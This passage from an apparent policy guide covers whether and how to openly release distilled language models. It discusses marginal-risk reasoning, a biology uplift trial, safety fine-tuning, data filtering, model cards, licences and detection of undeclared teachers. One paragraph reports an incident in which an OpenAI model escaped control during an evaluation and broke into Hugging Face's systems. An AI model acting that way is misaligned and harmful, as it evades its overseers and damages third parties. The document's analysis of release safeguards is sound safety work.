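Critics of marginal risk object that every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the illustration, suppose that ten developers, one after another, each publish a model that beats the best open model by three points. All ten can truthfully report a small increase, but together they add

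10 × 3 = 30 points.

The best open score rises from 45 to 75, which is higher than the proprietary teacher's score.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make a large increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. The developer of the student model scoring 52 could first publish versions that score 48 and 50, so that no step exceeds three points.

One proposed answer is a fixed limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they use marginal risk. If the limit on the imaginary test were 60, five of the three-point releases could go ahead and the sixth could not. Agreeing on the number is difficult. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly, and OpenAI did not disclose the scores that would have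 stopped the release of gpt-oss.

Another answer is to measure added risk from a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and recommends that developers state which they use. If the best tools of 2023 scored 10 on the imaginary test, the student scoring 52 adds 42 points and the last of the ten later releases adds 65, which makes the gradual increase obvious.

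Measuring added risk from a fixed date has the opposite weakness. The student model scoring 24 then adds 14 points, although withholding it would protect hardly anyone while the model scoring 45 remains available. Developers should therefore report both figures, using the fixed date to show how far the total risk has grown and the best open model to show what their release contributes.

The 2025 report also recommends improving society's defences, which can keep added risk low even as models improve. Better defences would reduce what someone could do with a model that scores 75, but they take time and money, and developers who publish models rarely pay for them.

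### Whether withholding a model achieves anything

Developers can reply that holding back a release achieves little when others publish similar work. OpenAI's gpt-oss offers some support for this. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations. People would soon have had similar models even if OpenAI had withheld its own.

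Leading companies apply the same reasoning to their safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety frameworks of thirteen AI organisations and found that at least six considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor.

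Williams and colleagues think that when one dangerous model is already available, adding another would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only under conditions that often fail. They were writing about companies' safeguards, but the same conditions matter for a student model. People who intend harm would have to know about the existing model, but a release from a famous university might reach many who had never heard of that model. They would also have to be able to switch to the existing model easily, which they couldn't do if it needs expensive hardware and the student doesn't. Finally, the two models would have to be no more useful together than separately, but one might be better at chemistry and the other at planning.

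The argument is even weaker for accidental harm. If a model gives bad medical advice, each additional user is another person who may follow it, however many equally bad models already exist.

The argument is also stronger for models that people can already download than for models that someone is expected to publish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how companies could all become reckless by counting on their competitors' future recklessness. Suppose a rival will probably match the student scoring 52 in three months. Withholding the student gains only those three months, but software companies could use that time to repair flaws it can find. Waiting also leaves the developer free to publish later, whereas a published model can't be taken back if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

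Courts may also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who became ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mining company could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. It is unknown whether judges would treat open models this way.

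### From a test score to actual harm

All these comparisons use scores on written or computer-based tests, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean someone can do more harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models change it. For biology, the best evidence about that change comes from a laboratory trial.

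*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that represent steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers were off, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight releases.

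Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the easiest of the three, growing human cells, 68.8% of those with models succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without, which was just short of statistically significant. Participants with models also tended to get further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

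The trial's results suggest that a very large benefit from those models is unlikely, but they can't exclude a moderate one. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks only about 36% of the time. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

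In a computer-based study from a similar period, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A developer with only these scores would have expected models to help novices much more in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

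One explanation was that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. In one core task, participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before starting the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with access to models had requested the correct materials, and 12 of them completed the task. But many had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

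Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so a new trial could find more benefit. They can't tell whether the people who received bad advice would have succeeded with good advice, because some would have made practical errors later. But the trial is weak evidence about current models.

The trial remains useful for judging weaker student models. The models it tested included OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI also used as a comparison for gpt-oss. If a student model with its refusals removed does clearly worse than o3 in biology, even with good tools, it is unlikely to help novices more than the models in the trial did. The trial provides no such reassurance about a student model that does better than o3. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who are better at recognising wrong advice.

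Few developers could run their own trial, since this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. In a personal account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are reliable. This schedule works for a proprietary model because its owner can strengthen the safeguards after a worrying result. The organiser acknowledges that the schedule doesn't work for releases that developers can't reverse, so anyone publishing weights has to rely on trials of earlier models.

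Even a clear laboratory result would leave the probability of an attack uncertain. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median answer was 0.3%. If a new trial found that models made success five times as likely, it would rise to 0.7%. For an outbreak that killed 100,000 people, the increase corresponds to

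0.4% × 100,000 = 400 expected deaths.

This figure covers all available models, so a single release would account for only part of it. It is also very uncertain, since the middle half of the original forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference.

Official assessments have changed along with the models. In 2024, NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a US Commerce Department study of open weights, concluded that no model at the time gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that the added risk in cybersecurity was uncertain. The study by Zhang and colleagues shows why the conclusion about biology may no longer hold, at least for the parts of the work done on a computer.

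The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as one way to assess open models, and repeats the warning that small increases in risk can add up. It estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. A comparison between a student model and the best open model is therefore likely to become outdated quickly.

### What a release makes possible

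Open release has benefits, and a developer who counts only the risks will withhold too much. Researchers need a model's weights for many kinds of safety work, including studies of how its internal activity produces its answers. They also need the model to remain available. Kapoor and colleagues note that some experiments can no longer be repeated because companies have retired the proprietary models involved. Some research also requires the dataset, which is an argument for publishing it. For example, researchers need the teacher model's text to find out whether a student model learned a bias from it.

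Smaller companies can adapt an open model that they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and many businesses built on it for far less. The overall effect on competition is less certain. Developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, so they miss feedback that helps proprietary companies improve, and open release doesn't make the market for AI chips less concentrated. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 called the overall effect on market concentration a key gap in the evidence.

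Privacy is a more straightforward advantage. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company. NTIA pointed out that security teams benefit for the same reason.

*开放权重模型升温 全球协同治理提速* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped control during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safety filters of leading American models blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. GLM-5.2 had refused nothing in SaferAI's tests of offensive hacking. That lack of refusals worried evaluators, but it also made the model useful to the victim of an attack.

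Developers should also compare a model's benefits with what is already available. Publishing a student that is a general assistant and does nothing better than existing open models adds little risk but also little value. A student scoring 24 on the imaginary test could still be worth publishing if it were the first good model in a neglected language, or if its complete training records let researchers study distillation. Publishing the student scoring 52 requires a stronger justification, because other people would bear the risk of its extra seven points. Its developer should explain what users could do with the weights that they couldn't do with the model scoring 45 or through a hosted service.

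## Choosing the form of release, the protections and the documentation

After estimating how much risk a release would add, a developer can choose among several ways to publish. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face described them in 2023 as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. More open releases allow more research but leave the developer less able to correct a mistake.

### From a paper alone to open weights

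| Form of release | What the developer still controls | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | The model and the data | Checking the argument, or repeating the work from scratch |
| Hosted use | Filters, accounts, logs and the version people reach | Studying the model's answers |
| Gated access to weights | Who receives a copy, and on what conditions | Retraining and study of the model's internals, by approved people |
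| Staged release | Whether and when to open the next stage | More at each stage |
| Open weights | The official download page and later versions | Any study, repeatable for as long as copies exist |

Hosting a model gives the developer more control than any other form of release that lets outsiders try it. The developer pays for the computing behind every answer, and hosting costs were one reason Stanford closed Alpaca's demo. A hosted service can also let outsiders fine-tune the model without receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who uses such a service as a trial before an open release will usually not want to restrict the data outsiders train on, since the trial should show what people would do with the weights.

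With gated access, the developer checks who applicants are before sending them the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists such "know your customer" checks among its procedural safeguards. The developer can also have applicants sign an agreement, which is a firmer contract than a licence file that nobody has to accept, and keep their addresses to send warnings later. But if one recipient posts the weights publicly, the developer permanently loses control over who can get them.

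In a staged release, the developer starts with a hosted service or a few approved researchers and watches what happens before giving more people access. This can reveal accidental harms and common misuses. It is less likely to reveal a serious attacker, who has good reason to wait for the weights, which can be used without monitoring. The developer should write down beforehand which findings would stop the next stage. Tencent's team did not do this for its personas.

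Some schemes fall between hosting and open weights, but they don't suit most student models. A developer can keep a few of the model's layers on a server and let users run the rest, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. Another scheme encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current versions can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while a typical student has billions.

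A public file is more useful to some people than to others. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between releasing a component and making it accessible, which also depends on cost, ease of use and documentation. They estimate that hosting Llama 3.1 405B oneself takes at least eight data-centre processors, which together cost about $200,000, not including servers. An eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 can run on a personal computer. Distillation therefore removes a practical barrier that limits misuse of the largest open models, and a simple chat interface removes another. The same changes help honest users with little money or technical training.

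The form of release should depend on how the student model compares with existing models. If it has no dangerous abilities beyond those of models people can already download and run, restricting access mostly inconveniences researchers. A student model like the hypothetical one that outscored specialists on virus work should stay private while selected specialists test it.

### Restoring refusals with safety examples

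Outside filters can protect a hosted model, but a downloaded model keeps only the protections in its weights. The easiest way to add such protections is to mix harmful requests, paired with safe answers, into the training data.

In an early test, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 instructions from Alpaca's data. They read 50 of the resulting model's answers to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. They then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 added safety examples, whose answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and were mostly refusals.

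Between 500 and 1,000 examples made the model much less harmful and barely changed its scores on three general benchmarks. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious in responding to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") were more likely to obey harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on such instructions. A developer should therefore include harmful requests phrased in several ways, along with harmless requests that sound alarming.

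Reasoning models are harder to repair, because safety examples written in another model's style can damage their reasoning. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had each student write its own examples:

1. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful request, and recorded the student's reasoning and answer.
2. They collected the student's ordinary answers to harmless requests.
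3. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, discarded any answer it considered unsafe.
4. They fine-tuned the student on the rest, without the added instruction, so that it would learn to refuse unprompted.

One of the student models in the ThinkSafe paper was the eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The paper compared ThinkSafe with several other methods, including DirectRefusal, SafeChain and STAR-1. DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse immediately, without reasoning. SafeChain uses safe answers and reasoning from R1, and STAR-1 uses 1,000 selected examples from a larger teacher.

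| Method | Harmful answers on HarmBench (%) | Needless refusals (%) | Average reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 32.4 | 50.0 | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 44.5 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 21.3 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 27.1 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe preserved nearly all of this student's reasoning ability and caused few needless refusals, but STAR-1 left fewer harmful answers. The results were better on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, where ThinkSafe cut harmful answers from 35.1% to 9.1%.

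Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for using the student's own answers. Suppose that a share α of a student's answers to some prompt are safe, and that a developer trains it towards a set of safe answers r. Then

D(r, student) = −log α + D(r, student's own safe answers),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is the unavoidable change involved in becoming safe. The second is zero only if r matches the student's own safe answers, so a teacher's answers usually require a larger change. The added instruction to refuse also shifts the student's answers somewhat, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence alone does not determine how well the model performs afterwards.

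Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to select the training answers and to count harmful answers, so the scores may not reflect kinds of harm the classifier overlooks. A developer who uses the method should have people or a different classifier check the result. The method also relies on the student still being able to recognise a harmful request, which a base model that never had safety training may be unable to do.

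Writing the examples and training on them took only about three hours for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Most student models should get at least this much repair, because it protects ordinary users and stops casual attempts at misuse. It does little against someone willing to retrain the model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model is harder to misuse if it never learned dangerous information than if it was trained to withhold it. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's initial training data. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, reports that the filtering was over ten times more effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train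 the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while removing toxic language or narrower scientific topics does not. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss had little effect, but developers publish too few details for anyone to say exactly why one attempt works and another fails. It is also unclear how to remove knowledge of computer attacks without removing the closely related knowledge that defenders need.

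Search tools weaken the protection further. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a text containing the answer. Human novices are worse than experts at finding these texts, and a model trained without this knowledge may be worse at it too, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models.

Most developers of student models can't use this method fully, because someone else chose the base model's initial training data. They can choose a base model whose developer documented good filtering, and avoid undoing that work. A filtered base model that then learns from a teacher's detailed answers about virology may regain much of what its developer left out. This is another reason to search a synthetic dataset for dangerous subjects, even if the developer plans to publish only the model.

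Developers who train entirely on synthetic text have more control, since they choose every source document. In *It's All Training*, PleIAs started from a list of important Wikipedia articles, then added 8,698 more on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps found during evaluation. This was reasonable for a general model, but it shows how wanting better scores pushes a developer to include more specialist knowledge.

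### Training that resists tampering

Some researchers try to make the finished weights hard to retrain for harm, and they often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other people attack the same kinds of models, the best protection lasts only several hundred training steps.

These figures use different units, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A step usually processes several examples, so 300 steps at 32 examples per step would use 9,600 examples. Even so, the protection is modest. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though the attacker also needs suitable training data. Methods that survive repeated retraining often make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

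The UK AI Security Institute's safeguards researchers gave best-guess ratings to the available techniques and considered two especially important. These were curating the training data to reduce the risk and giving auditors full access to the model so they can measure it. Their judgement fits the evidence on tampering, because an auditor with full access can retrain the model as an attacker would. They also saw some value in publishing removable content filters with the weights, because companies building products on the model can use them to prevent accidents.

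Few developers report doing much of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The developers of six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only gpt-oss's developers reported testing the model after harmful retraining. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Some may have done more than they documented, but people who download a model can rely only on what its developer reports.

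### What a model card should contain

Most developers already publish a model card. Chae and colleagues found one for 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, but found safety-specific fields for 75.2% and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for only 21.2%. More popular models were no better documented. Documentation varied mostly by company, with Meta and Google mentioning safety more often than Alibaba's Qwen team.

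The cards probably contain less information than some of these counts suggest. Chae and colleagues report that 256 cards covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but they counted any card that contained at least one keyword from a list that included forms of the word "capability". A card could therefore have counted just because it mentioned a model's reasoning capabilities.

To improve on this, Chae and colleagues drafted a safety card for open-weight models. Its most useful section for a student model covers heritage. Developers name every model that influenced theirs, including models whose weights they did not use, and mark whether each one generated training data, supplied answers to imitate, gave feedback or only ran benchmarks. They also note what the influence may have affected, such as reasoning, style or refusals, and estimate the share of training data involved.

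Here is how the developer of an invented mathematics model might complete the main fields:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5 7B, with the exact version |
| Upstream models | DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B |
| Type of influence | R1 wrote reasoning traces; Qwen3 scored answers during training |
| Possible effects | Reasoning, style and perhaps refusals |
| Share of fine-tuning data | 95% from R1 |
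| Synthetic data checks | Removed duplicates; classifier and human readers screened for harm |
| Not known | Which other models R1 and Qwen3 learned from |
| Tests after distillation | Complied with 18% of harmful requests; base model 6% |

The last row matters most because the card has separate boxes for safety tests run after adding synthetic data, tests run after distillation, and a comparison with the base model. A developer who only copied the base model's safety results would have to leave these boxes empty, and readers could see that nobody had tested the student. Other fields cover attempts to get around the model's refusals, the effort needed to remove those refusals, and known failures.

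Chae and colleagues make benchmark scores optional in the draft card because they consider a model's origin more informative. For a student model both matter, since the same teacher can produce a weak student or a dangerous one. The card also has no set field for what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals. Developers should add that result and the date each teacher produced its data, because the date determines which terms apply.

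Anyone who modifies the model should replace the model card or update it with new test results. Chae and colleagues want each card to warn that its safety results apply only to that exact release. They acknowledge that documentation tends to get lost as people modify and repost models, and suggest that hosting sites automatically pass along information about a model's origin.

### Licences that restrict use

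An acceptable use policy has little legal force if the licence contradicts it. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers 223 of the 500 models, gives everyone broad rights to use, change and redistribute the work. Its full list of conditions for redistribution doesn't include a ban on surveillance or fraud. If a developer publishes a separate page of forbidden uses, a user can reply that the licence already permits them. This applies to most of Alibaba's Qwen models, which carry Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy, but the model cards don't refer to it.

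Developers have to choose between an open source licence and enforceable limits on use, because the Open Source Initiative's rules forbid licences from discriminating against any field of activity. Meta chose limits and built its use policy into the Llama licence.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with Meta's use policy attached. The revision covers outputs as well as weights, replaces the usual copyright notice with a model card, and lets the licensor end the licence after a serious breach. It also allows distillation, but if a model trained on the outputs is distributed, its name must begin with the original model's name. This rule would become unworkable if many licences adopted it, because a model trained on the outputs of five such models would need a name that began with all five names.

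The developer of a student model may have little choice of licence. If the base model's licence restricts use, the developer has to pass the restriction on. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, carry both the MIT licence and the terms of their original base models, so someone who reads only the MIT licence will miss some of the conditions. If the developer is free to choose, a restrictive licence is worth considering for a model with a specific, foreseeable misuse, such as imitating real people. It gives the developer a basis for asking a hosting site to remove a harmful copy, but it won't deter a criminal, and courts may decide that nobody owns the weights.

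### Objections to more documentation

Chae and colleagues anticipate the criticism that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, cost a lot and inform hardly anyone. They reply that model cards are for technically capable developers, who can use the information, and that doing too little voluntarily may invite stricter laws. This is a fair reply, but they also say that a card shouldn't overwhelm its readers, and their draft has well over a hundred boxes and blanks. A small team could reasonably start with the sections on heritage, tests after distillation and known limits.

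Another criticism is that developers will describe their own models too favourably. Chae and colleagues think selective reporting becomes harder when the card, use policy and licence all have to agree. But a developer can write three consistent documents that all leave out the same embarrassing result. Their other suggestion, checks by outside auditors and hosting sites, is stronger because it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

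Critics may also say that nobody can enforce a licence against anonymous users around the world. Chae and colleagues largely accept this. They want hosting sites to make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading, take reports of misuse, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures would give sites such as Hugging Face a good deal of power, and would work only while people used those sites.

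They reply to researchers who fear new burdens that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and that standard cards make models easier to compare. The second benefit is plausible for student models, whose ancestry is hard to trace largely because records are inconsistent.

### What papers say about safeguards

Researchers who submit to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, state in a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Safeguards suggested in the guidelines include usage rules, restricted access and safety filters. Researchers answer "N/A" if their paper poses no such risk.

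Papers can give very different answers to this question. *ARA* (2026), on checking whether research can be reproduced, answers "N/A" and states in one sentence that its method and dataset carry no risk of misuse. *JudgmentBench* (2026), on ways of judging the quality of answers, responds "Yes" and refers to an appendix.

The PleIAs team also answered "N/A", but gave reasons that readers can check. Its models use about a billion parameters or fewer at a time, its corpus comes from encyclopaedic sources, and an outside classifier rated the corpus as very safe. This is a reasonable case for the models but a weaker one for the dataset, since others can use the text to train much larger models or combine it with other data.

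The question is part of the problem, because authors consider safeguards only after deciding that the risk is high, and they don't have to explain how they decided. A better answer would add two sentences, one comparing the student model's dangerous abilities with its base model's and one naming the best alternative that people can already download.

### Finding a teacher that nobody declared

Outsiders don't have to rely entirely on a developer's account of which teachers it used. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for traces of a teacher in the student's predictions. They need an earlier version of the student, such as its base model, and text from each suspected teacher. For each piece of text they calculate

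score = (earlier version's loss) − (student's loss),

where loss measures how badly a model predicts the text. If the earlier version's loss on R1's writing is 1.1 and the student's is 0.8, the score is 0.3. The teacher with the highest scores is the likeliest source. Comparing the two versions matters because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict.

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students on the outputs of known teachers and kept the 19 that distillation had improved. For these, the method picked the right teacher out of four candidates almost every time. In one set of experiments, 32 training examples were enough. In the main test, the method also picked R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of all seven published R1 students, although the researchers didn't know the prompts that had produced the data for most of them.

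Deciding whether a model had any of the suspected teachers is harder, because the tester has to choose how large a gap between the two best candidates counts as evidence. One threshold was right in 85.5% of the controlled cases but only 53.6% of the cases with published models, little better than guessing. Choosing the threshold from other students of the same teacher raised accuracy on the published models to 92.9%. When a controlled teacher was missing from the examples used to set the threshold, accuracy was 60.5%, and the method wrongly named a teacher for 5 of the 19 students after their true teacher was removed from the candidates.

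Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues used R1's final answers without its reasoning traces, the method never identified R1. Outsiders would face the same problem with proprietary reasoning models, whose owners conceal the full traces. The owners, who have the traces, could still run the test on any student with published weights.

Rawat and colleagues also tested some models with disputed or unknown origins. They compared QwQ-32B with a preview version that Alibaba had released before R1, and R1 was the best match as its teacher. They call this result preliminary because their method assumes a single teacher at the last stage of training, and real models often have several. If it is correct, R1 also indirectly influenced OpenThinker3-7B, whose developers trained it on QwQ-32B's traces. The same test could help a developer who has inherited data or a base model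 with an "unknown" teacher, but a match would be a reason to ask questions, not proof of the teacher's identity.

A teacher model's owner can also take steps in advance to make training on its outputs detectable. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adjust a teacher's choice of words so that any student trained on its answers acquires a detectable statistical pattern. In tests on mathematics, conversation and programming, their method gave stronger detection than earlier ones with little loss of quality, even when they didn't know the student's design. Anyone who trains on a proprietary model's outputs should therefore assume that its owner may be able to tell. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, can identify an image model's likely teachers using the student's weights and access to the candidate teachers,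 but they did not test language models.

Detection can show only a student model's origin. Many teacher models have licences that permit distillation, so a match doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, or whether the student is safe. Detection does make false or incomplete model cards riskier for the people who write them.

### After the release

Developers lose most of their control over a model when they publish its weights, but they can still help afterward. The proposed safety card includes a contact for safety concerns, a procedure for reporting flaws and a date for the next review. A small research group should use an address that several people read and that will keep working after a student graduates. The group should also state that it won't take legal action against people who test the model in good faith, since some major developers still discourage such tests with legal terms or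 technical obstacles, according to Casper and colleagues. The main limit of a contact address is that the people most likely to find a dangerous use have no reason to report it.

The developer should test the model again when the earlier results may no longer hold, such as after a report of serious misuse or the appearance of a new way of removing refusals, better tools for AI agents, or a much stronger teacher whose outputs could improve the student. Retesting can't change the copies that people already have, but it can show that a release has become more dangerous. The developer can then warn defenders and use the results when deciding about the next model.

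If a test or report reveals a fault, the developer can update the model card and post a notice on the download page. People who already downloaded the model may never see either, but the developer can write to them directly if access was gated. A public notice about a dangerous ability in open weights also shows attackers what every old copy can do, whereas the owner of a hosted model can repair the fault before describing it. The developer of an open model can describe the problem publicly in general terms and send the details privately to people who can defend against it, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software.

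Modified copies are even harder to find. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone that one model descends from another, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping these relationships across a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Watermarks in a model's weights can also disappear after fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model.

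Withdrawal is the last resort. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, and suggests offering a safer replacement so that people stop using the harmful version sooner. A replacement works best for faults that users also dislike, such as bad medical advice. Someone who wants a model for fraud will keep the old version, and WizardLM-2 is still available years after Microsoft deleted it. Models already trained on a withdrawn dataset will also remain in use. The developer should still act quickly, because more copies are made each day the official page stays open. The page should then carry a notice explaining the withdrawal and linking to the replacement.
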